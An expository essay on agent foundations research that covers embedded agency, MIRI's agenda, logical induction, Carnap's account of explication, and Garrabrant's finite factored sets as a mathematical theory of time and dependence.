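# Turning philosophical questions into mathematics in agent foundations

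## What agent foundations studies

Agent foundations is a field of research that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about what agents are, how they reason and how they choose. It draws on philosophy, logic, probability theory and computer science, and its problems usually begin as informal questions. One such question is whether a choice or its result comes first when an agent predicts the result and makes the choice because of that prediction.

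A choice brings about its result, but a prediction about that result comes before the choice. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview with one of the field's leading researchers, the host Daniel Filan illustrated this difficulty with the board game Go. A player predicts what will follow from a move, plays it, and the expected result follows. If the prediction is a simplified picture of what really happens, then the prediction depends on what happens, the move depends on the prediction, and what happens depends on the move. These dependencies form a loop, and the diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to represent causes and effects do not allow loops.

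One can reply that a forecast is a separate event in the player's head, built from past experience, so no later event influences an earlier one. This reply is probably good enough for an ordinary Go player, but it is weaker when the forecaster is a program that runs an exact copy of the player's reasoning. The forecast and the choice are then the same calculation in two places, and the order in which they happen is a poor guide to which depends on which.

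Ordinary decision theory does not help much here, because it takes the point at issue for granted. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) condenses its usual recipe to arg max f(a), which means looking up the value f(a) of what each available action a would lead to and taking the action with the highest value. The function f is an input to the recipe, so whoever writes it down has already decided what depends on what.

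### Agents inside the world they reason about

Demski and Garrabrant explain the gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, and she has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Embedded agency is the problem of how an agent in Emmy's position could reason and choose well.

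There is a good theory for Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

A simple choice shows what Emmy lacks. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well, it may know beforehand that it will take the ten. To justify this choice, it has to compare the ten with the five, and the common way to do so is with conditional probability, where the probability of B given A is P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A). But the agent assigns probability zero to taking the five, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

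An agent that works by logical proof can get stuck or, worse, choose the smaller of two payoffs. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and receives whichever it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there were a proof of "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". Given enough time, the program would find the proof and take the five, which would make the first half of the sentence true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the program's own logic can prove this.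 Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, is that if a system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, it can prove P. The sentence therefore does have a proof, and the program takes the five.

Every step of the argument is valid. The mistake is reading "if I take the ten" as just a logical conditional. Demski and Garrabrant list how to read it correctly among the field's major open problems.

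### Where the field grew up

Most of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In a strategy update a decade later, MIRI dated its focus on agent foundations from 2013. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced a programme by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein with six topics:

- corrigibility, meaning an agent's readiness to let its makers correct it;
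- idealised decision theory;
- reasoning under logical uncertainty, for instance about a mathematical statement that one has neither proved nor refuted;
- "Vingean reflection", or how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself;
- realistic world-models;
- the learning of values.

The argument for such abstract topics was that it is not enough for a system to seem to behave well, and that one also needs a theoretical understanding of why confidence in it is justified. The name came later, in July 2016, when MIRI retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning.

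MIRI calls the goal of this research "deconfusion". In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares defined it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a child, or a good mathematician in 1700, might accept that 8 plus infinity is infinity, subtract infinity from both sides, and get 8 = 0. Someone who has learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others later developed can avoid this mistake without being as clever as Cantor, because one person can pass deconfusion on to another. Soares claimed only partial success for MIRI's own results. He considered logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, an interesting hint about such reasoning but not a full answer.

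Others in the field describe the aim similarly. *Deconfusion*, a short page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, and says that the work has not yet succeeded. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair hopes for a mathematical account that would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. Researchers disagree about whether a formal definition answers the question that prompted it.

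MIRI, the institute that started the field, announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that the work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Their pessimism was more about timing than about the mathematics, and the same announcement praised the team's output.

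The remaining field is small and scattered but still active. Dovetail, which Altair leads with Alfred Harwood, won a grant from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2025 and was still recruiting mathematicians in April 2026 (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for about 35 places at the third conference in a series, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists ten papers under agent foundations and names Demski, Altair and Sam Eisenstat among the people involved. It classes Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, in which about three people work on a mathematical theory of agents, as a neighbouring programme.

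### Probability, information and preference

The field's theories rest on a few standard ideas, and two coin flips are enough to illustrate nearly all of them.

The sample space is the set of all possible outcomes. For two coin flips it is {HH, HT, TH, TT}, and with fair coins each outcome has probability 1/4. A random variable assigns a value to every outcome. For example, the number of heads is 2 on HH, 1 on HT and TH, and 0 on TT.

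A partition divides a set into non-empty, non-overlapping parts that together cover it. Every random variable yields a partition when we group the outcomes that share a value. When two coins are flipped, the number of heads gives the parts {HH}, {HT, TH} and {TT}, and the result of the first coin gives {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. Garrabrant suggested on AXRP that a partition can be thought of as a question. "Do the coins match?" is the partition into {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}, and answering it means naming the part that contains the actual outcome.

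Replacing a variable with its partition discards the labels. A variable that records the first coin as "heads" or "tails" has the same partition as one that records it as 1 or 0. Garrabrant regards this as an advantage because he thinks the only real thing about a variable is the information it carries. Partitions also differ in how detailed they are. Anyone who knows the number of heads can work out whether the coins match, but not the reverse, so the partition by number of heads is finer and the partition by matching is coarser.

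Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Equivalently, the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. For example, two fair coins both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Less obviously, the first coin is also independent of whether the coins match, because they match half the time whether the first lands heads or tails. This second independence depends on the coins being fair. If each lands heads nine times in ten, the chance of a match is 0.82 at the outset and 0.9 once the first coin has landed heads. The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases.

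Two variables are conditionally independent if they are independent given the value of some third variable. For example, a bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random and flips it twice. The chance of heads on the second flip is 3/4 beforehand and 5/6 after a first head, because a head is evidence for the two-headed coin. The flips are therefore not independent, but they are independent conditional on which coin was drawn, because someone who knows the coin learns nothing more about the second flip from the first. The coin's identity is a latent variable, one that we postulate to explain or organise others. Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Flips of two fair coins are independent, but anyone who learns that the results match can infer the second from the first.

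Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the values. One fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and two have 2 bits. The number of heads in two flips has 1.5 bits, which is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find it. The first question is whether there was exactly one head. Half the time the answer is yes, and otherwise one more question determines the number. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits per flip. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after learning something else. Once we have seen the first flip, the number of heads has only two possible values, equally likely, so 1 bit of the original 1.5 remains.

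A utility is a number representing how good an outcome is to someone, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. If a bet has utility 12 for a person when two fair coins both land heads and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is 1/4 × 12 = 3. Someone who maximises expected utility would prefer a guaranteed utility of 4 to the bet, but would prefer the bet to a guaranteed utility of 2.

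The classic argument for choosing by this average is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It assumes four axioms about preferences between gambles. The first three are completeness, transitivity and continuity. Completeness means that, of any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble whose possible outcomes are A and C is exactly as good as B.

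The remaining axiom is called independence, though it is unrelated to the independence of variables. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and is offered two gambles on the first coin. Both give water on tails, but on heads one gives tea and the other coffee. The axiom requires this person to prefer the gamble with tea, even if we replace the water in both gambles with anything else or change the chance of heads to any other number above zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that the preferences determine this function except for its zero point and its unit.

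### Four questions

Garrabrant's finite factored sets address what makes one thing earlier than another by deriving an order in time from partitions of a set of possibilities. Kosoy's instrumental reward functions deal with what an agent's rewards can be about when it never sees the state of the world directly. They identify each state with the way it would respond to every course of action. Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from the question of what a concept is, and treats concepts as a scheme for storing answers so that each new question requires little retrieval. An account of choice as bargaining covers how one agent should choose when it has several aims, or several possible selves, to satisfy. It replaces the weighted sum of expected utility with a product of gains, and the independence axiom no longer holds.

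## How a question is turned into a mathematical object

Each of these four theories starts from a question in ordinary words and ends with theorems. Getting from one to the other usually takes five steps:

1. Fix the question, and list some cases that any answer must get right.
2. Choose what to take as given.
3. Define a mathematical object to stand for the thing in question.
4. Prove a theorem that ties the object to something already understood.
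5. Translate the theorem back into an answer to the original question.

This breakdown is a reconstruction, though researchers describe most of its steps in their own accounts of the work. They do not follow it as a procedure, and they often go back to an early step when a later one fails.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, contrasts the field with science and mathematics. Scientists look for a theory that fits what they observe, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, by almost entirely mathematical means, and is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Ruthenis similarly writes in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that researchers have yet to agree on whether to define agents as idealised utility maximisers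 or by their structure. The essay *We are confused about agency* recommends first stating narrowly which confusion about agency one means.

Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, describes the work as "turning philosophy into math" and explains why the choice of definition matters. Suppose engineers want a device whose stray radio signal reveals nothing about its internal signals. Requiring zero correlation between the two is not enough. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but a listener who receives a 0 knows the internal signal exactly. A better requirement is zero mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other on average. In this example it is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, no listener could learn anything about the internal signal from the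 leak by any method. For Wentworth, the real test of a definition is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties we expect of the concept.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Logical induction is a good example of the method. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. One in ten seems a sensible answer for someone without time to compute the digit, but it violates standard probability theory. Under that theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Whatever the digit is, its value is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit too.

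In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It was unclear what would count as a satisfactory answer, so they collected 17 requirements, mostly from earlier writers. One is that a reasoner who cannot predict a distant digit of π should give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Another is that if a program produces a single number, the probabilities that it will produce 0 and that it will produce 1 should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has run it. A third is that a reasoner should not be certain of a mathematical statement without a proof.

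One requirement on the list is that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law should approach certainty that the law holds. No computable method can do this for every such law and also reach logically consistent beliefs in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the requirement about general laws.

"Logical Induction" takes as given a slow source of theorems, which adds to a list of proved statements every day. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The paper also takes as given a standard of efficiency, by which a strategy is efficient if the time it needs on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ + 5.

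The third is an old way of interpreting probabilities as prices. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 60% should be willing to pay or accept 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this idea to defend the laws of probability. They argued that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks these laws a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which that person loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for unproved statements, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can win every time. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bets but limited the bookmaker's computing power as well.

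"Logical Induction" defines a market as a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂ and so on. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a share in the statement φ, which is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a strategy that places orders each day based on the prices so far, and Tᵢ stands for its trades on day i. To value its trades up to day n, we consider every way of labelling statements true or false that basic logic allows, given the theorems on that day's list. Each labelling W gives these trades a net value W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), which counts the cash spent and received. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all labellings still allowed on each day, are bounded below but not above, which means it can make unlimited gains at limited risk. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently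 computable trader exploits it.

A market that always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents fails the criterion. A trader can buy one share every day, risking 50 cents each time until the theorem appears on the list. Every share bought after that is sure to be worth a dollar, so the trader risks only a fixed sum in total but gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining labelling makes at least one of the two statements true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

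Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. They need this condition because prices and trades depend on each other. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents it is worth a dollar, so traders want to buy. At 50 cents or more it is worthless, so they want to sell. If they switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price balances the market. If their orders vary continuously, a trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

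### What the criterion delivers

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every such source of theorems. Their algorithm runs through all the efficient traders and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It combines the copies into one fund, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). Each day it sets prices that keep the fund's possible gain so small that the total never exceeds a fixed sum. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, a copy with a large enough budget could too. The other copies can lose at most $2 of the fund's money in total, so the fund would also make unlimited gains. The prices prevent this, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

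The criterion constrains the prices of statements that are easy to write down but hard to prove. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no proof covers all inputs at once. For each input n, running the program proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take far longer than n days. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth statement on day n still approaches a dollar as n grows. Otherwise a trader could wait for a day when that day's statement cost less than 99 cents, buy one share, hold it until the proof appeared, and start again. The trader would earn at least a cent each round and never risk more than a dollar.

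The market also gives sensible prices to claims about digits of π that are hard to compute. A program can compute the nth digit efficiently, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for these digits to be computed in time. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite selection of these positions where sevens are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays there until there is time to compute the digit. They assume, but do not prove, that the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense.

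The algorithm was built to be computable and to prevent any efficient strategy from exploiting it. These were only two of the 17 requirements, but ten more turned out to follow. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning, because the definition does not mention digits, frequencies or consistency.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". Faster hardware would not remove all of the difficulty, because no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could give, for every provable statement and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of a dollar. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day when the price was further from a dollar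 than the program allowed. We would find a proof if one exists, and otherwise we would find such a day, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below a dollar. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

In plain terms, the answer is roughly that a limited reasoner's probabilities are good if no efficient bettor can win unlimited amounts from them at limited risk. This criterion constrains only the long run. A logical inductor remains one if we change its probabilities on finitely many days, so it may assign any probability to a given statement today. The algorithm is also a poor guide to how people should revise their beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, that how it updates its probabilities is not very transparent.

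### Turing and Shannon

Altair compares agent foundations to the theory of computation. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Alan Turing set out to answer a question about the decidability of mathematical propositions that Kurt Gödel's 1931 work had left open. To prove that no general method can decide them, one has to define exactly what counts as a method. Commenters on Altair's post seem right to dispute its suggestion that Turing developed the theory so that people could build better computers.

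Turing's 1936 paper, excerpted in Epstein and Carnielli's *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989), starts from a person calculating with pencil and paper. The sheet of paper can be treated as a tape divided into squares. The person uses finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. For similar reasons, the person can take in only a limited number of squares at once and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Each elementary step changes at most one symbol or moves attention a limited distance. A simple machine can do all of this, so Turing defined a computable number as one whose decimal expansion a machine can write down.

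Turing admitted that any argument for this definition must ultimately appeal to intuition. He also supported it by proving it equivalent to Alonzo Church's definition and showing that it covers large classes of familiar numbers. Emil Post, who had independently arrived at a very similar analysis, considered it a working hypothesis that Church's exact concept matches the informal one. He thought that calling this a definition hid a discovery about the limits of human mathematical ability, and that the discovery needed continual verification.

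Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information began with three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, and it should grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely. It should also give the same total if we split a choice into stages and weight each later stage by how often we need it. For example, the number of heads in two coin flips has an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. Whether the two flips match accounts for 1 bit, and which side they both show accounts for half a bit, because we need to ask that only half the time. Shannon proved that only entropy meets these requirements, apart from the choice of unit, but he thought the real justification was what one could do with the definition. Entropy sets the limit on how far one can compress messages without losing anything. Shannon deliberately left the meaning of messages out of the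 theory, so his definition does not cover everything that people call information.

### Carnap's account of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described it as exchanging an inexact concept for an exact one that can do its work. Temperature, for example, took over much of the work of "warm" and "cold". Carnap gave four requirements for the new concept:

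- similarity: it should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one;
- exactness: explicit rules should fix its use within a system of other exact concepts;
- fruitfulness: it should allow many general laws or theorems;
- simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

The new concept need not closely match the old one. People once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it let them make more true generalizations about the animals it covered. Carnap also thought the old concept was too vague for an explication to be strictly right or wrong, so one should ask whether it was satisfactory. P. F. Strawson objected that such a replacement may simply change the subject. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Carnap's book as an early source for the rule against certainty without proof, and count it among the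 works on probability that inspired their methods. Their criterion also fits Carnap's account of explication well. It is exact and fruitful, it can be stated in a sentence once the terms are defined, and it departs from ordinary usage mainly by judging beliefs over an infinite future.

### Five tests for a formal answer

Carnap's requirements are rather general. Five more specific questions make it easier to judge a theory of time, reward, concepts or choice.

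Getting a clear case wrong counts heavily against a definition unless there is a separate reason to give up the case. Logical induction does not meet the requirement about general laws, but the proof that no computable and consistent method could meet it is a good reason to excuse the failure.

Some assumptions in a formalization are made for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it makes the proofs easier, and they note that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. Other assumptions do more to determine the answer, such as the idea that a belief is a willingness to bet.

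Stated requirements vary in how tightly they constrain a definition. Shannon's requirements determine the formula for entropy up to a choice of unit, while many different markets satisfy the logical induction criterion, so that criterion only narrows the choice of probabilities.

One test of a mathematical definition is whether it leads to results that nobody built into it. A theorem that only spells out what the definition already says is weak support. Turing's definition of computability has much stronger support, because it led to a proof that no general method can decide which mathematical statements are provable.

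Logical induction has trouble with questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The probability it assigns to a refuted statement goes to zero, so probabilities conditional on that statement are not guaranteed to be sensible. For example, an agent that has proved it will take a ten-dollar bill faces this problem when it considers what would happen if it took a five-dollar bill instead.

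## Time defined by partitions of a set

Finite factored sets are Garrabrant's account of what makes one thing earlier than another. They grew out of Judea Pearl's work on causation, which shows how statistics can sometimes reveal the order of causes and effects. Pearl's method starts from a given list of variables, and Garrabrant wanted a theory that didn't need one.

In Pearl's loop-free graphs, arrows run from causes to effects. In an example from Garrabrant's slides for the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, the season affects both whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains, each of these affects whether the pavement is wet, and wetness makes it slippery. A test called d-separation identifies which variables are independent, and *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. A collider is a variable on a path where two arrows meet head to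 head, such as wetness between sprinkler and rain. A set C of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in C, or a collider that is not in C and has no direct or indirect effects in C. Two variables are d-separated given C if C blocks every path between them. They are then independent given C in every probability distribution that fits the graph. For example, sprinkler and rain are independent once we know the season. If we also learn that the pavement is wet, they become dependent, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler was probably on.

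This test also lets us infer arrows from statistics. Suppose A and B are independent, each is related to C, and A and B become dependent once we know C. If no unlisted variable affects more than one of the three, and the independence is not a numerical coincidence, then the only graph that fits has arrows from A and B into C, so A and B come before C.

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, describes Pearl's theory as a deep advance, but objects that its conclusions depend heavily on the choice of variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for instance, may base all later reasoning on the wrong variables. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, a transcript of his talk, he says that Pearl is "kind of cheating" for this reason. The philosopher of science James Woodward also points out, in *The problem of variable choice* (2016), that many methods of causal inference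 yield different conclusions about the same system when researchers describe it with different variables.

One could try to avoid the choice by applying Pearl's method to every variable that can be defined on the sample space, but many of these variables are functions of one another, and graphs handle such variables badly. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show this with an average and a noisy measurement of it. For example, the energies of a gas's particles determine its temperature, and a thermometer measures the temperature with some random error. The reading is independent of the energies given the temperature, and independent of the temperature given the energies. In any graph, d-separations representing these two independences would together imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and the temperature, which is false. So no graph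 has d-separations that match the actual independences.

### Factorisations

Garrabrant starts from a finite set S of possibilities and treats every partition of S as a variable. He uses a factorisation of S in place of Pearl's graph. A factorisation is a set of partitions, called factors, each with more than one part, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element of S. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations.

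The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has three partitions into two equal parts. One separates the small numbers from the large, one the even from the odd, and one the inner numbers (1 and 2) from the outer (0 and 3). Size and parity together form a factorisation, because each combination of answers picks out one number. "Large and even", for example, picks out 2. Any other two of the three partitions also work. All three together do not, because no number is small, even and inner. The set therefore has four factorisations:

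- the single factor {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}};
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}, or size with parity;
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, or size with inner and outer;
- {{0, 2}, {1, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, or parity with inner and outer.

Garrabrant presents factorisations as the multiplicative counterpart of partitions. A partition expresses S as a disjoint union of parts whose sizes add up to the size of S. A factorisation expresses S as a product, like a grid with each cell located by its row and column, and the numbers of parts in the factors multiply to give the size of S. The definitions are almost identical in wording, with "non-empty subsets" in the definition of a partition and "non-trivial partitions" in that of a factorisation.

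It follows that a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorisation, the one with a single factor. A set of six elements has 61: the single-factor one and 60 that combine a factor with two parts and one with three parts. There are 60 of these because there are ten ways to split six elements into two groups of three, and for each split, six ways to pair the members of one group with those of the other. A set of eight has 1,681 factorisations, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million.

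These counts were missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of over 300,000 sequences that mathematicians use to check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. Garrabrant (2021) added them on 30 April of that year. The Bell numbers, which count partitions, are sequence number 110 in the same database. Garrabrant told AXRP that the gap shocked him, and that it seemed a very objective test of whether the idea was new. The gap is good evidence of novelty, but it doesn't show whether factorisations are the right basis for a theory of time.

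### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines which part of X an element lies in. If the factors are size and parity, the history of the inner–outer partition contains both, because neither alone determines whether a number is inner or outer.

Garrabrant proves that there is always a single smallest set by showing that if two sets of factors, C and D, are each enough to fix the part of X, then the factors they share are enough too. Suppose two elements s and t agree on all the shared factors. Since every combination of parts picks out an element, some element r matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others. Because C is enough to fix the part of X, r lies in the same part as s. But r also matches t on every factor in D, so all three elements lie in the same part.

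The proof depends on the partitions forming a factorisation. If we wrongly accepted size, parity and inner–outer as three factors of {0, 1, 2, 3}, we could work out a number's parity either from parity itself or from the other two. These two sets of factors have none in common, so parity would have no unique history.

Two further definitions follow from history:

- X and Y are orthogonal when h(X) and h(Y) have no factor in common.
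- X is before Y when every factor in h(X) is also in h(Y), and strictly before Y when h(Y) contains at least one more.

Garrabrant suggests thinking of the factors as independent sources of randomness, or as the basic facts that everything else is built from. On this reading, X is before Y when everything that goes into X also goes into Y. "Before" includes ties, so two different partitions with the same history are each before the other. A coarser partition is before a finer one whatever the factors are, because any factors that determine the finer one also determine the coarser one.

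### The two-bit example

The main example uses the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. X is the partition by the first bit, {{00, 01}, {10, 11}}, and Y is the partition by the second bit, {{00, 10}, {01, 11}}. V is the partition by whether the bits are equal, {{00, 11}, {01, 10}}.

Let the factors be X and V. The history of X is then {X} and the history of V is {V}, so X and V are orthogonal. To find the second bit, we need both the first bit and whether the two bits are equal, so the history of Y is {X, V}. This strictly contains the histories of X and V, so both are strictly before Y. Neither X nor V is before the other.

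If we choose different factors, the order changes:

| Factors | h(X) | h(Y) | h(V) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and V | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | X and V before Y |
| X and Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y before V |
| Y and V | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | Y and V before X |
| the four single strings, S | {S} | {S} | {S} | all tied |

The first two rows correspond to different ways to produce a string. In one, someone flips a coin for the first bit and another to decide whether to repeat that bit or write the opposite. In the other, someone flips a coin for each bit and then checks whether the bits are equal. Both methods can produce all four strings, so the set of strings alone does not determine the order.

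A factorisation is therefore a substantive claim about how the possibilities arise. Garrabrant intends to infer facts about the factors from probabilities. If someone always had to supply the factors by hand, Garrabrant would only have replaced Pearl's list of variables with a list of factors that needs just as much support.

### Time without histories

Garrabrant also proves that X is before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X. If the history of X lies inside the history of Y, any partition whose history shares no factor with Y's shares none with X's. Conversely, suppose some factor b is in the history of X but not in that of Y. Then b, which is itself a partition, is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

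When the factors are X and V, the only partition orthogonal to Y is the trivial one with a single part, which is orthogonal to every partition. So X is before Y. Y is not before X, because V is orthogonal to X but not to Y.

This version derives the order from orthogonality alone, without clocks, arrows or histories. The idea is that anything unrelated to a result is also unrelated to whatever went into producing that result. Garrabrant considers this a natural interpretation of time that is not tied to the details of factored sets. The 2024 paper renames the relation "structural time" and says that the theorem justifies the name philosophically, but defers the argument. The theorem shows that the relation is natural to define, but whether it deserves to be called time depends on how well it handles ordinary cases.

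### How much of "earlier" the definition captures

The definition works well for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell is alive or dead and its next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. In his talk, Garrabrant takes the starting cells as the factors. The history of a cell's state contains nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. One cell's state is strictly before another's when it belongs to an earlier step and the cells are close enough for the first to influence the second in the steps between.

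A cell at step 1 is thus not before a cell at step 5 that is ten columns away. Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in relativity, where the light cone of an earlier point lies inside that of a later one. Relativity also gives no fixed order to events too far apart for light to pass between them, which is a good reason to leave such pairs of cells unordered.

The definition also agrees with causal graphs. For a graph with one arrow from A to B, where each variable is 0 or 1, Garrabrant and colleagues use three factors: the value of A, the value B takes if A is 0, and the value B takes if A is 1. The history of A contains only the first factor and the history of B contains all three, so A is strictly before B. They prove that, with the same construction on any finite graph without loops, one variable is strictly before another exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the first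 to the second.

They also claim that if the values of the factors become known one after another, an earlier variable's value is always determined no later than a later one's. This is true only if "determined" means fixed whatever the known values are. Suppose two coins land one after the other. "Did both land heads?" and "Did at least one land heads?" have the same history, so each is before the other. But if the first coin lands tails, it settles only the first question, and if it lands heads, it settles only the second. Garrabrant acknowledged a similar point on AXRP, explaining that we have to specify in advance all the factors we will use. The definition therefore doesn't account for the possibility of learning an answer early.

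A more serious problem is that the theory's time order can disagree with physical time. A commenter on *Finite Factored Sets: Orthogonality and Time*, an online version of the theory, considered a physical system whose laws work equally well in both directions of time, with factors that describe its state at time 0. In the theory's order, states at time 2 come after states at time 1, as they should, but states at time −2 also come after states at time −1. What happens at a place at time 1 also comes before what happens there at time −2. The choice of factors alone determines the direction of time here. The commenter thought the symmetry appropriate, since the laws do not distinguish past from future, but was unsure what to make of the comparison between time 1 and time −2.

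The same commenter pointed out that a computer's output can be before its input in Garrabrant's sense. Suppose a program determines whether a number is even, and we consider only possibilities in which it works correctly. The output is then a coarser partition than the input, so it is before the input, even though the program produces it afterwards. The commenter expected this result to disappear if we include cases where the computation never takes place, and was inclined to see it as an advantage of the theory.

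The definition clearly gets this case wrong by the ordinary meaning of "earlier", but Garrabrant has a separate reason for accepting the result. He holds a view he calls "variable non-realism", in which a variable is only the information it carries, so a variable and an exact copy of it are the same variable. A letter written on Monday and a photocopy made on Friday would therefore have the same place in the order. This is consistent, but it means that the theory describes which facts depend on which, not when events happen.

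For problems about prediction, dependence may well be the more useful kind of order. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects a person to take that box and leave a second one. If the prediction is perfect, Garrabrant prefers to treat the prediction and the choice as one variable at a single point in "logical time", which can differ from physical time.

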